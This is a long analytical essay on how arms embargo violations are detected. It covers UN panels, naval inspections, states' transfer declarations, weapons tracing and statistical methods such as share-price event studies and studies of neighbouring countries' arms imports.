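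Monitoring varies even under a permanent panel. Former panel members, including some who had worked on Libya, told LeBrun and Rigual that outgoing experts passed only limited data to their successors. They also said that help from UN peacekeeping missions was fundamental to their work but varied greatly between countries. Reported violations could therefore fall after one well-connected investigator leaves, or after a mission whose patrols had been passing on tips closes.

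Those a panel names may also argue that it has overcounted violations. The Singapore shipbuilder Penguin International sold two vessels to a Dubai company in December 2024, and they were later shipped to Benghazi in eastern Libya. The panel classified one as a naval-type fast patrol vessel and the other, a landing craft, as dual-use, and treated their transfer as a violation. In November 2026 Penguin objected that both were commercial designs and had left its yard without weapons, according to The Straits Times' *UN says Singapore’s Penguin International broke Libya arms embargo* (2026).

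Neither the panel nor Penguin disputes that the vessels reached Libya, but they disagree about what kind of vessels they were. The absence of guns on delivery does not settle the question, since a buyer can add them later. The panel did not recommend sanctions against Penguin, which is consistent with a minor or unwitting role but does not withdraw the finding. Penguin answered the panel's questions in 2025 but says it learned of the published report only in September 2026, about six months after it appeared. A count of violations made during those months would have included a case that Penguin had not yet publicly contested.

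### What a naval patrol can and cannot inspect

The European Union added a second monitor in 2020, a naval operation called IRINI that patrols the Mediterranean off Libya. Its crews question merchant ships by radio, visit some with the captain's agreement, and board those they have reason to suspect. In roughly its first three years, the operation hailed more than 8,000 ships, boarded about two dozen, and diverted three whose cargo it judged to breach the embargo.

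In IRINI's judgement, about one in eight of the ships it boarded was therefore carrying forbidden cargo. That share cannot be applied to the thousands of ships it only hailed, because IRINI's crews chose which ships to board on suspicion. The share also leaves out some of the most suspicious ships, because Türkiye repeatedly refused consent for inspections of ships flying its flag. The Security Council allows inspections on the high seas off Libya, but the inspecting navy must first make a good-faith effort to obtain the flag state's consent.

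In June 2020 Turkish warships escorted the freighter *Çirkin*, which continued to Libya without an inspection. That November, German soldiers boarded the *Roseline A* and broke off their search after Türkiye objected. They had found nothing by then, but that is weak evidence about the containers they had not opened. In a tally of confirmed breaches only, a ship that refused inspection looks the same as one that passed.

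IRINI's powers also stop at the coast. It could watch suspicious flights with aircraft and satellite images, but it could not force a plane down or search a lorry crossing from Egypt. Türkiye, which supplied the government in Tripoli largely by sea, complained that the operation favoured the rival forces in the east, whose supplies came mostly by air and land. Whatever the EU intended, this limit biases the evidence. If IRINI's seizures were the only record, suppliers who used aircraft would look more law-abiding than those who used ships.

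### North Korea after its panel ended

The UN's panel on North Korea worked for almost 15 years. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate, with 13 Council members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions stayed in force, including the ban on North Korean arms exports.

In its last months, the panel had been examining reports that North Korea was sending arms to Russia for use in Ukraine. Russia justified its veto by arguing that the panel had come to repeat biased Western information and that the Council should review the sanctions every year. Russia may have acted both for these reasons and to avoid scrutiny. But when a government suspected of a breach votes to end the investigation, the absence of later reports is even weaker evidence of compliance than when a panel closes for lack of money, because a guilty government has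 more reason to cast that vote.

In October 2024 eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. In its first report (May 2025), on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, the team concluded that North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024, along with at least 100 ballistic missiles, and had sent more than 11,000 troops to fight. In its second report (October 2025), on cybercrime and overseas IT workers, the team estimated that North Korea stole about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025.

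The panel's reports of violations stopped in the spring of 2024. According to the team, some of the largest breaches in the history of the sanctions were under way at the time.

The new team has weaknesses that the panel did not. Its members are all governments opposed to North Korea's weapons programmes, and they do not include Russia or China. They draw on their own intelligence, which outsiders often cannot check. But other evidence supports some of the team's central claims. Russia and North Korea both acknowledged in April 2025 that North Korean troops had fought for Russia, and investigators identified North Korean missile debris in Ukraine.

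The team has also chosen a subject for each report, whereas the panel covered the whole range of sanctions at regular intervals. If a report about hacking does not mention coal shipments, that does not show that North Korea has stopped exporting coal. Comparing counts from the panel's last years with those from the team's first years therefore requires matching the topics first.

### Iran and a dispute over whether the ban exists

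Vetoes in the Security Council ended the expert panel for the Iran sanctions in 2026. Britain maintains that the sanctions remain in force. If so, Iran, like North Korea, is under restrictions that no UN panel is monitoring.

The UN had lifted most of its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council that they were triggering the return of those sanctions, which came back into force in September after a 30-day waiting period. Russia and China argue that this step had no legal effect because the three states had broken the deal themselves and had not followed its procedure for settling disputes. In their view, the Council resolution that endorsed the deal expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, along with its remaining restrictions on Iran.

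The disagreement affects the count more than the loss of a panel does. Suppose a ship delivers missile parts to Iran and newspapers publish satellite photographs of the unloading. Britain would call this a violation, while Russia and China would call it lawful trade. Because the sanctions committee decides by consensus, it could not record a breach, even though all its members agreed on what the ship had carried. The absence of committee findings would be almost as likely if such deliveries were common as if they had never happened, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

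### Sudan and the unpublished report

The UN panel on Sudan is still in place, but Security Council members have disagreed about releasing its work. In October 2025, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the army since 2023, captured the city of El Fasher in Darfur, the region under embargo.

The panel had described outside support for the RSF well before then. Its report of early 2024 was leaked, and the text appeared in Sudan War Monitor's *Full Text* before the UN officially released it. The panel corroborated earlier reports that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was supplying the group. Flight trackers had documented cargo planes flying from the UAE to Amdjaras in eastern Chad. Sources among armed groups and tribal leaders said lorries then carried weapons from the airport into Darfur in small convoys. The account of the cargo depended heavily on these local sources,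 because flight data can show that a plane landed but not what it unloaded.

In July 2026, according to El Espectador's *Lobos del Desierto*, the panel told the Council that the UAE had supported the RSF with mercenaries and that Colombian fighters had trained at two military sites in Abu Dhabi. Bahrain, then a Council member, objected, and the report stayed unpublished. allAfrica's *UN Report Says UAE Firm Hired Colombian Mercenaries to Fight in Sudan* cites a New York Times account that Bahrain acted at the UAE's request, which the UAE denies.

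By October Britain was calling for the Darfur experts' report to be published. An adviser to Sudan's army-led authorities questioned Britain's consistency, since it was still licensing military exports to the UAE, according to allAfrica's *UK Call to Publish Darfur Experts' Report Raises Questions Over Military Exports* (2026). The story came from Sudan's state news agency, which speaks for one side in the war, but the criticism points to a conflict of interest shared by many Council members, which sell arms to accused governments and also help decide what the public learns about them.

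Another confidential report reached the Council in early November and leaked within days. According to Bloomberg's *UAE Backed Colombian Mercenaries Fighting in Sudan, UN Finds*, the panel said it had established "conclusively" that Global Security Services Group, a private security company based in the UAE, had hired the Colombians. The fighters had passed through a UAE-linked base in Somalia and then operated drones and artillery in Darfur.

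During those four months, someone counting only published panel findings would have missed the July accusation. Unlike in Somalia in 1998, when the UN had nobody to investigate, investigators in Sudan had detected the alleged violation and reported it to the Council, but the process failed at the last step, publication.

The UN fact-finding mission on Sudan was able to publish because it answers to the Human Rights Council, so Bahrain's objection in the sanctions committee could not hold up its work. In September 2026 it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a transnational network had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign personnel, according to Africanews' *Transnational network fuelling war in Sudan, UN report claims* (2026). The mission said that people and companies operating from or linked to the UAE had played a significant role. It also reported that foreign drones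 had strengthened the Sudanese army, but called its findings on outside support for the army preliminary. The list of findings against the army's suppliers may therefore be shorter partly because the investigation was incomplete.

The mission's conclusions support the panel's, though the two are not fully independent if they spoke to the same former fighters or used the same company records. The UAE disputes both. In reply to the mission, it said it had supplied no arms to any party since the war began and called for allegations to be based on verified and independently corroborated information, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE denies involvement in Sudan civil war, responds to independent mission report* (2026). It also says its authorities have investigated the security company and given the panel their findings.

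The UAE also points to its own enforcement. In April 2026 its attorney general sent 13 defendants and six companies to trial on charges that included trafficking in military equipment. The case is evidence that the authorities pursue some arms smuggling. But prosecutors said the deals had served the Sudanese army, which accuses the UAE of arming its enemy, the RSF. A government can prosecute many violations by its opponents' suppliers without prosecuting any by its allies, so this case has little bearing on whether anyone in the UAE supplied the RSF.

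The UAE's demand for verified evidence is reasonable, and outsiders could test the panel's case more easily if they could read it. Keeping a report confidential can also harm an innocent party. The Somalia panel described an aircraft that delivered banknotes to a faction leader in June 1992 while still carrying UN markings. Many Somalis believed it had also carried weapons. The UN investigated and concluded that it had not, but never published the result. The panel thought the failure to publish had encouraged Somalis and others to believe they need not obey the embargo.

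## States' own declarations compared with other records

The UN Register of Conventional Arms and the Arms Trade Treaty both ask governments to declare their arms transfers once a year. Reporting to the Register, which the General Assembly created in 1991, is voluntary, but the treaty legally requires its 118 parties to report. Neither has inspectors to check the declarations, so anyone who suspects an omission must find another record of the same weapons.

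### Late, missing and confidential reports

In 2025, 75 of the UN's 193 members reported to the Register, up from 71 in 2024, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. More than 90 states reported for almost every year of the 1990s, according to the UN Department for Disarmament Affairs' *United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (2001).

Low participation would matter less if all the biggest exporters reported, because an exporter's report also names its customers. UNODA cites an estimate that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade, on the grounds that the largest exporters report fairly consistently. That estimate looks doubtful for 2024. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) lists the states that had reported to the Register for that year by 5 October 2025, and the United States, Russia and France, three of the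 world's largest arms exporters, are not among them. They may have reported later, but without their reports the Register was missing a large part of the trade.

Treaty reports on 2025 were due from 115 parties by 31 May 2026. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by an official of the treaty's secretariat, shows that 70 had arrived by late August, about 47 on time and 23 late. The other 45, or 39 per cent, were missing. Some 30 per cent of the submitted reports were confidential, available to other parties but not to the public, so the public could see about 49 of the 115 reports due.

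The reporting rate is now 87 per cent for 2015 and 61 per cent for 2025, but this comparison exaggerates the decline because states have had ten years to send in overdue reports for 2015. At the first annual conference after each year, the rate was 72 per cent for 2015 and 61 per cent for 2025. The number of reports submitted by then rose from about 44 to 70 because membership had grown.

Many missing reports are probably due to understaffed ministries rather than secret arms deals. Stohl and Bramlett counted 23 parties that had never submitted a report, and 17 of those were among the world's least developed countries or small island states. But France, which has enough officials, had also not submitted its 2024 treaty report by October 2025.

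Confidential reports are harder to interpret. Costa and Holtom (2026), in *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers*, found that four states restricted their reports on 2015, compared with 24 for 2024. Ten of those 24 reported publicly to the Register on the same year. Cyprus declared in the Register that it had imported and exported nothing. China published its exports of major weapons there, but not of small arms, which are the weapons that militias under embargo are most likely to want. Stohl and Bramlett ask whether some states are reluctant to make their small arms exports public, but people outside the treaty cannot see the restricted reports to check.

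### What a nil return declares

A state with no transfers to declare should file a nil return, which states that it made none and distinguishes it from a state that did not respond. In their public treaty reports on 2024, Madagascar, Monaco, Palau and Sierra Leone declared no exports and no imports. Few people would doubt Monaco or Palau, but mostly because they already know that both states are tiny and have little need for weapons such as tanks, and the returns add little to that confidence.

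A nil return can also leave out small arms. The Register's basic nil return covers seven categories of major weapons, such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft. A government that also wants to declare no trade in small arms has to file a wider version. A government that bought 10,000 assault rifles and no major weapons could therefore truthfully file the basic return.

States can also file a "rolling" nil return, which lasts three years provided they do not intend to trade any major weapons in that time. For the later years, the return is a statement of plans. If a war breaks out in the second year, the government may change its plans while the return still stands.

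Suppose one government sold no weapons last year and filed a nil return. Another secretly sold 5,000 rifles to a militia under embargo and filed nothing, and a third made the same secret sale but filed a nil return. All three would have zero reported embargo violations. Checking for missing treaty reports would identify only the second government and leave the third grouped with the honest one. Pressure on states to submit reports may therefore raise reporting rates without making hidden sales easier to find.

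If nobody checks, a government hiding arms sales may file a nil return, which declares that it made none, as readily as a government that really made none, in which case the return is not evidence either way. Lying is riskier when someone else holds a record of the same sale.

### Mirror comparison

The most obvious check on a state's declaration is the declaration of the other party to the sale. In a mirror comparison, an analyst compares one country's declared exports to another with that country's declared imports from the first, for the same type of weapon and the same year. If one government declared a number of weapons and the other a value, she has to convert them to the same unit. She then removes any difference that timing or definitions could explain. Any remaining difference may be due to concealment, but she still needs other evidence, such as shipping papers, to tell which government's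 figure is wrong.

Few Arms Trade Treaty reports contain enough detail to compare with other records. The Arms Trade Treaty Monitor, a research project that reviews the reports every year, checks whether a state reports publicly, breaks its figures down by weapon type, names its trading partners, distinguishes authorised transfers from actual ones, and gives numbers or values. Only 26 parties, or 23 per cent, met all five conditions for 2024, according to the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026). The chance that two parties picked at random both met them is only about 5 per cent.

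Comparing totals does not solve this problem. The Monitor's researchers counted about 500,000 major weapons exported in the public reports for 2024, but only 30,000 imported. Alexandra Marksteiner, one of the researchers, explained that many of the largest importers have not joined the treaty. Most of the 470,000 weapons missing from the import reports presumably went to buyers who had no duty to report them.

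Customs records for ordinary goods are much fuller. China and the United States both record their trade with each other, and for 2025 China declared $112 billion more in exports to the United States than American officials recorded as arriving, according to The Deep Dive's *$112 Billion in Chinese Goods Slipped Past Trump’s Tariffs Last Year* (2026). The article infers that roughly a quarter of Chinese shipments evaded tariffs, but the gap is in value, so it cannot show how many shipments were involved. If every importer declared goods at three-quarters of their true price, the gap would be just as large even though customs had recorded every shipment. Parcels that one country counts and the other leaves out could also contribute.

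The change in the gap over time is better evidence of evasion. Before Donald Trump's first-term tariffs, the United States consistently recorded more imports from China than China recorded exports to it. Since around 2020, China has recorded the larger figure, and the gap has widened as tariffs have risen. A fixed difference in accounting methods would not produce that pattern, but evasion could, because higher tariffs give importers more reason to understate what they bring in. Evasion probably explains part of the $112 billion, but how much cannot be calculated from the two totals alone.

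### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

Two governments' declarations of the same arms transfer can disagree even when both are honest. One reason is that the UN Register of Conventional Arms lets each state decide when a transfer takes effect. If an exporter counts 20 tanks when they leave port in December and the importer counts them when they arrive in January, their figures will disagree in both years. Adding the two years together removes the difference.

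The treaty also lets states report either the transfers they authorised or those that took place. For 2024 Germany reported actual exports of major weapons but authorised exports of small arms. It noted that its licences set maximum quantities and can last for more than a year. If Germany licenses the export of 1,000 rifles but the buyer takes only 400, Germany's figure will be 600 higher than the buyer's even though neither has hidden anything.

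Declarations are also hard to compare because states have never agreed on a common definition of a transfer for the Register. Under its guidelines, a transfer can happen without a weapon crossing a border, for example when a foreign army hands its host country the vehicles it has been storing there. An official who works from customs records could easily miss such a transfer. The Czech Republic leaves arms from other EU members out of its declared imports because those members already report them as exports. Its import figures will therefore almost always differ from an EU supplier's export figures.

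Re-exports can make a single sale look like two. If Norway sells Estonia guns that were made in Germany, Estonia might list Germany as the source while Norway lists Estonia as the customer. The Register's form has a column for the country of origin to prevent this. But of the 22 states that publicly declared exports of major weapons in their treaty reports for 2024, only four named another country as the origin of any of those weapons. Some of the rest may have sold only weapons they had made themselves.

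A government may also withhold information openly. Poland stated that its 2024 report did not include donations to Ukraine, and the treaty allows states to leave out national security information. Poland's statement would explain why donated weapons appeared in Ukrainian records but not in Polish ones.

A single mismatch between records is weak evidence of a violation because there are so many innocent explanations. A match can be equally weak evidence of compliance, since a seller and a buyer who agree to hide a shipment will both leave it out of their records. Mirror comparison works best when only one side has a reason to lie, as with tariffs, but in an embargo-breaking deal both sides usually have one.

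### Notifications to the committee on the Congo

In 2008 the Security Council lifted its last restrictions on arms purchases by the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but supplier states still had to notify the sanctions committee before each delivery.

*Arms Transfers to the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (Bromley and Holtom, 2010), a SIPRI study of the first two years of notifications, found that some suppliers notified the committee while others were less forthcoming. The notifications that did arrive were often incomplete or late.

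Some of these failures may have been honest mistakes. Bromley and Holtom urged the committee to clarify which state must report a transfer that passes through several intermediaries. If a broker in one country buys rifles in a second and ships them through a third, each government may assume that another will send the notification. They also recommended that the UN's group of experts list absent and incomplete notifications more systematically. Without such a list, the absence of notifications from a state does not show that it supplied nothing.

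From January 2016, any export of Iranian arms needed the Security Council's advance approval. By the end of 2017 the Council had received no requests, according to Bromley and Wezeman, even though UN investigators had found Iranian missiles and drones in Yemen. Some of those weapons could have arrived in 2015, after the Yemen embargo began but before the approval rule applied. But governments clearly knew how to use the approval system, since in the same two years four states made 24 requests to send Iran goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that restricts nuclear exports. States ask permission for trade they are willing to disclose, so the lack of requests for arms exports is weak evidence that Iran was not exporting arms.

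### Tracing recovered weapons

Weapons recovered in war zones can provide a record that does not depend on what governments declare. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation based in Britain, sends investigators to document these weapons, and the Small Arms Survey in Geneva also studies how they reach their users. An investigator notes a rifle's markings and serial number, then asks the manufacturer or the exporting government who bought it. She asks each later owner the same question until one cannot show where the rifle went next, and that is usually the last lawful owner. Governments run similar inquiries by sharing manufacturing records, transfer documents and licensing data, according to UNODA.

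Tracing weapons can add to what states declare, as a UN panel's work on Somalia shows. In January 2019 the Islamist group al-Shabaab attacked the Dusit hotel complex in Nairobi. The serial number of one weapon from the attack indicated that it probably came from a consignment of 3,500 rifles that Somalia's government bought from Ethiopia in 2013, according to The EastAfrican's *UN team says Somalia prolonging arms embargo on itself* (2019). Kenyan police had found four more of these rifles when they arrested al-Shabaab suspects in 2018. In another case, illegal dealers in Mogadishu and Baidoa had 38 weapons, which suggested that poorly paid soldiers might have been selling them.

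Mirror comparison could not have revealed this, because the rifles were diverted after the sale. Ethiopia could truthfully have declared that it sold 3,500 rifles, and Somalia that it bought them. The panel found that Somalia had improved its reporting of arms imports but still kept poor records of what it gave to units in the field. Somalia also refused the panel access to important storage sites. The trace therefore could not show whether al-Shabaab had captured the rifles in battle or bought them from soldiers.

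Recovered weapons are not a random sample of the weapons in a war. The five rifles found in Kenya are about 0.14 per cent of the consignment, but the share that reached al-Shabaab could be far higher, because investigators never examine most diverted rifles. Police recover weapons from attackers and from suspects they catch. Investigators see more weapons where it is safe to work, and they can seldom trace a rifle whose serial number has been filed off.

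Those who recover weapons may also choose which ones to show investigators. While investigating arms supplies to the Houthi forces in Yemen, UN officials examined drones and boat components that Saudi Arabia said it had recovered there. Saudi Arabia was fighting the Houthis and accusing Iran of arming them, so it had strong reason to present Iranian equipment and little reason to present weapons that had leaked from its own allies. Careful tracing can still establish where each item came from, but even if nine out of ten items shown were Iranian, the Iranian share of the whole Houthi arsenal could be different.

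### Biological weapons declarations

Investigators can compare a state's trade records with a trading partner's only if there was a trade, and they can trace a weapon only if someone has recovered it. Neither method works when a state secretly makes weapons at home and never uses them. An AI developer's reports on its own training runs may be similarly hard to check.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They submitted 17 declarations in 1987 and a record 113 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). The 2024 declarations came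 from only about 60 per cent of the parties, and their number does not show whether they are true.

The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention and took part in the early exchanges of information under it, but it did not declare the vast biological weapons programme it was running. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly developed vaccines and medicines. A foreign official could not have detected the omission from the text of the Soviet declaration, because a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that grows them for weapons.

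One warning sign came in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons facility, but the Soviet government for years blamed contaminated meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. That year, Russia reported through the same system of declarations that the offensive programme had continued until March 1992, so it had been running throughout the years when Soviet declarations disclosed no such programme.

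## Statistical traces of hidden arms sales

An undeclared arms sale may still affect something researchers can measure, such as the seller's share price or a neighbouring country's arms imports. Economists and political scientists have used these side effects to look for unreported embargo violations. Their methods test whether the behaviour of many companies or countries is consistent with everyone obeying the embargo, but they cannot identify a particular shipment.

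### Share prices and news from a war

The people who run an arms company, and investors close to them, may know about its illegal sales even if UN investigators do not. In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009) reasoned that these people would trade the company's shares when news changed its prospects, moving the share price.

Suppose a ceasefire collapses in a country under an arms embargo. A manufacturer that obeys the embargo must now wait longer to sell there legally, so its share price should fall or stay the same. A manufacturer that sells there secretly can expect more orders, and the embargo will keep its law-abiding competitors away for longer, so its share price should rise. News of peace should have the opposite effects.

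This reasoning assumes that worse fighting prolongs embargoes. The data support this, though there are few cases. An embargo was still in force a year later in all seven cases where fighting had suddenly worsened, compared with seven of the nine where it had suddenly eased.

DellaVigna and La Ferrara studied 153 publicly traded arms manufacturers and eight UN embargoes between 1990 and 2005, on Angola, Ethiopia and Eritrea, Liberia, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Somalia, Sudan and the former Yugoslavia. They picked 18 events that suddenly changed the level of fighting during an embargo. Eight increased it, such as a coup attempt in Sierra Leone in January 1999, and ten reduced it, such as the killing of Angola's rebel leader in February 2002. Investors react only to unexpected news, so the researchers counted newswire stories and generally kept events that at least doubled coverage of the country.

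For each company and event, the researchers calculated an abnormal return, the part of a share's rise or fall that the overall market's movement does not explain. Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1.2 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent. If the market rises 1 per cent around the date of a battle and the shares rise 2.2 per cent, the abnormal return is 1 percentage point. They estimated the usual relationship from the previous year's prices, then added up the abnormal returns for the day before the event, the day itself and the day after. Economists call this method an event study and also use it to measure how investors respond to mergers and elections.

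The researchers could not observe which companies could break an embargo at little risk, so they grouped the companies by how corrupt experts judged their home countries to be. A company in a corrupt country is probably less likely to be investigated or punished.

| Companies based in | Average abnormal return after news of worse fighting | After news of less fighting | Effect of worse fighting, all 18 events combined |
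|---|---|---|---|
| Low-corruption countries | −0.54 points | +0.32 points | −0.42 points |
| High-corruption countries | +1.06 points | −0.49 points | +0.73 points |

The last column treats news of peace as the reverse of news of war, and on that measure the two groups differ by 1.15 points. After 13 of the 18 events, the share prices of companies in high-corruption countries moved in the direction expected if the companies were selling arms illegally. Share prices in the low-corruption group moved in the direction expected of law-abiding companies after 14 of the 18. If prices were equally likely to move either way, the chance of at least 13 matches would be about 5 per cent, and of at least 14 about 1.5 per cent.

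The gap was 2 points among small companies and 0.75 among the rest. This is consistent with illegal sales, because a secret million-dollar contract matters more to a small business. Grouping companies by how openly their home countries reported small-arms exports produced a gap of about the same size.

The researchers chose events using their own reading of each war as well as news counts, which could have biased the result. When they added 17 less surprising or less important events, the gap shrank to 0.69 points. When they used only news coverage, with thresholds so strict that just ten events remained, the gap was 1.04 points. It therefore seems unlikely that the effect came from picking convenient dates.

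### Other explanations for the price movements

DellaVigna and La Ferrara ran two placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist. In the first, they repeated the analysis 396 times using share prices from other days, up to 200 trading days before or after the real events. Only one of the false dates produced a gap between the groups as large as 1.15 points, and only seven produced a fall as large as 0.42 points among companies in low-corruption countries. In the second, they found no sign that the national stock markets on which the companies traded had reacted to the real events.

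These tests make coincidence unlikely, but war can help an arms manufacturer in legal ways. Armies use up old weapons and must eventually replace them, and frightened neighbouring countries may buy more. Companies in high-corruption countries may specialise in the kinds of weapons that poor countries use. These explanations should apply with or without an embargo, so the researchers examined 33 further events that took place when no embargo was in force. They found no difference between the two groups of companies.

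That result counts against the legal explanations, but it does not fully confirm the researchers' own theory. Their model predicts a smaller gap even without an embargo, because worse fighting makes a future embargo more likely and companies willing to break it would profit. With the figures they used, the model predicts a gap of about 0.4 points. For events before or after an embargo in the same eight places, they found a gap close to zero, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out 0.4.

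The researchers stated three caveats. The results are averages, so they do not show that most arms companies in high-corruption countries sell illegally, or that none in low-corruption countries do. The method also assumes that investors are well informed, which the researchers could not test. If investors believed that companies in corrupt countries broke embargoes, they might buy their shares after news of a battle even if no company had made an illegal sale. Finally, a manufacturer's share price would react in much the same way whether it broke the embargo directly or profited by selling to a middleman who did.

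The fall in the share prices of companies in low-corruption countries is evidence that embargoes partly work. If these companies had been selling freely despite the embargo, a longer embargo would not have hurt them. Their losses suggest that investors expected them to stay out of the market until they could legally return.

The researchers also estimated the profits from illegal sales. The median company in a high-corruption country was worth about $150 million, so a gap of 1.15 per cent amounts to about $1.7 million in market value. To convert this into a yearly profit, they had to assume how much each event changed the demand for weapons, which they could not measure. Their model gives a profit of $1.73 million a year if demand changed by 40 per cent and $2.17 million if it changed by 20 per cent. They summarised the estimates as roughly $1 million to $3 million per company, which would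 be easy to overlook in the accounts of a company worth $150 million.

### From averages to individual companies

DellaVigna and La Ferrara then tested each company separately. They counted a reaction as suspicious if the share price rose significantly after news of worse fighting during an embargo, or fell significantly after news of peace. Since a single reaction could easily be chance, they looked for chains of at least two significant reactions of this kind in the same conflict, one of which could be to an event outside the embargo.

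They found 23 chains at 19 companies. Liberia accounted for eight chains and Sudan for seven. Fourteen of the 23 were at companies based in low-corruption countries, as were the large majority of companies in the sample. An investigator who looked only at companies from corrupt countries would have missed most of the chains.

The researchers declined to name the companies because the procedure's error was substantial. They set their test so that chance alone should make about 5 per cent of reactions look suspicious. About 8 per cent did, so chance could explain more than half of them. About 9 per cent of reactions were significant in the opposite, law-abiding direction. Requiring a chain removes some of the errors, but it cannot remove them all in a test of about 145 companies.

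Two outside checks gave the chains modest support. Suspicious reactions were more common in conflicts on which UN investigators had written more reports, and among companies whose names appeared unusually often on the internet with the word "embargo". But these measures are rough, and a company might appear with that word because it was known for obeying embargoes.

None of the companies in the sample appeared in the UN reports, which mostly named brokers and other middlemen. DellaVigna and La Ferrara took this to mean that sales by larger companies were harder to detect, and that governments might be less willing to expose them. If they are right, the manufacturers' absence from the reports was misleading. But the manufacturers would also be absent if they were innocent and the brokers were selling weapons from old military stockpiles. The share-price evidence favours the first explanation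 for the group as a whole but is too weak to show which explanation is true of any one company.

Even a better test of this kind would cover only companies with traded shares. Several deliveries to Somalia in the 1990s came from the governments of Ethiopia and Eritrea, or through an Eritrean state company, so there was no share price to react.

In their master's thesis, *Detection of UN Arms Embargo Violators and Their Connections to Tax Havens*, Hagen and Hagen (2020) applied the method to later years, examining 108 companies, six embargoes and 60 events between 2005 and 2020. They treated a company as a possible violator if it had two significant suspicious reactions within the same embargo, and found 19 such companies.

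That number is close to what chance would produce, even though it sounds similar to the earlier one. Hagen and Hagen used a 5 per cent threshold, which gives an innocent company about a 2.5 per cent chance of a suspicious reaction to each event. If the 60 events were spread evenly over the six embargoes and reactions were independent, about 15 of the 108 companies would qualify even if all were innocent. The thesis therefore gives little independent support to the method. It also did not repeat the comparison between high- and low-corruption countries, so it is an extension of the original study, not a replication.

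### Arms imports by neighbouring countries

A neighbouring government can also import weapons openly and let some of them cross the border into an embargoed country. In 2005 the UN accused Rwanda and Uganda of routinely violating the embargo on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but both governments denied it. If such transfers are common, arms imports by the neighbours of embargoed countries should be higher than they otherwise would be.

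Ben Radford tested this with data on legal arms transfers in a 2014 Predictive Heuristics blog post, *Friends and Neighbors in the Arms Trade*. He estimated that embargoed countries imported 63 per cent fewer arms by value than they would have without the embargo, while their neighbours imported 38 per cent more. He thought many of the additional weapons were probably destined for the embargoed country.

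Kerim Can Kavakli, a reader of the post, objected that most embargoes probably apply to countries in civil war, whose neighbours may buy weapons because they fear the war will spread. He suggested checking whether the neighbours of embargoed countries bought more than the neighbours of any country in civil war. Radford replied that including a neighbouring civil war as a separate factor in the model should help account for such fears, and that many countries in civil war never come under embargo. Another reader noticed that one of Radford's maps showed Chile under embargo, and Radford traced this to a dataset that listed an Austrian embargo on Chile from 1995 to 2004. He said his results held with both embargo datasets he used, but the post did not go through journal peer review.

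Bove and Böhmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, later made the comparison that Kavakli wanted. They used SIPRI's figures on major weapons, such as aircraft, armoured vehicles and missiles, for 164 countries from 1960 to 2018. Among countries with a war next door, they compared those whose warring neighbour came under a mandatory UN or EU embargo with those whose neighbour did not. This difference-in-differences design compares the change in one group with the change in the other, assuming that both would have followed the same trend without the embargo.

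Imports rose by more than 70 per cent in countries next to a war under embargo, relative to countries next to a war without one. The statistical uncertainty is wide, ranging from about 30 to 130 per cent.

The 70 per cent figure may also misrepresent the typical neighbour. Bove and Böhmelt analysed the logarithm of imports, with a value of zero for a country that bought nothing and about 18 for an ordinary buyer. If an extra 3 per cent of neighbours went from buying no major weapons to buying an ordinary amount, the average logarithm would rise by about as much as the study found. The result could therefore come from a few countries that started buying, with no change in most others.

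Bove and Böhmelt considered several innocent explanations. An embargoed country might be more likely to attack its neighbours, which would then arm themselves. The neighbours of embargoed countries were no more likely to become involved in wars between states, though Bove and Böhmelt acknowledged that they may still have feared one. Manufacturers that had lost a customer might also have looked for new buyers nearby. Individual exporting countries did sell less to the embargoed country and more to its neighbours, but this would happen whether they were sending weapons to the embargoed country indirectly or selling surplus stock.

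The relationship between the neighbours is more revealing. Bove and Böhmelt found evidence of the effect only where the importing country and the embargoed one were not hostile to each other. A government arming itself out of fear would have more reason to do so next to an enemy, so the finding is better explained by diversion to a friendly neighbour. However, a government may also arm itself because it worries that a friendly neighbour will collapse.

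Even so, Bove and Böhmelt acknowledge that their study does not show that any weapon crossed a border. They do not know what share of the additional imports, if any, went to the embargoed country, and they recommend using the pattern to choose targets for investigation. Models of chip smuggling call for similar caution, since a country that imports more AI chips may be using them itself.

### Small arms in customs records

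Rifles and pistols are easier to smuggle than the aircraft and armoured vehicles in SIPRI's figures. In *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons*, Baronchelli, Caruso and Ricciuti (2021) looked for both restraint and smuggling in the customs records of 9,275 pairs of trading countries from 1990 to 2017. They relied mainly on exporters' figures. Where these were missing, they used importers' figures, a form of mirror comparison that supplied 28 per cent of the observations.

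The study used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from characteristics such as their wealth and the obstacles between them. It added the importer's military spending, whether the importer was in a civil war or under embargo, and how many of its neighbours were under embargo. Because the model compares each pair of countries with itself over time, permanent differences between pairs, such as distance, cannot explain the results.

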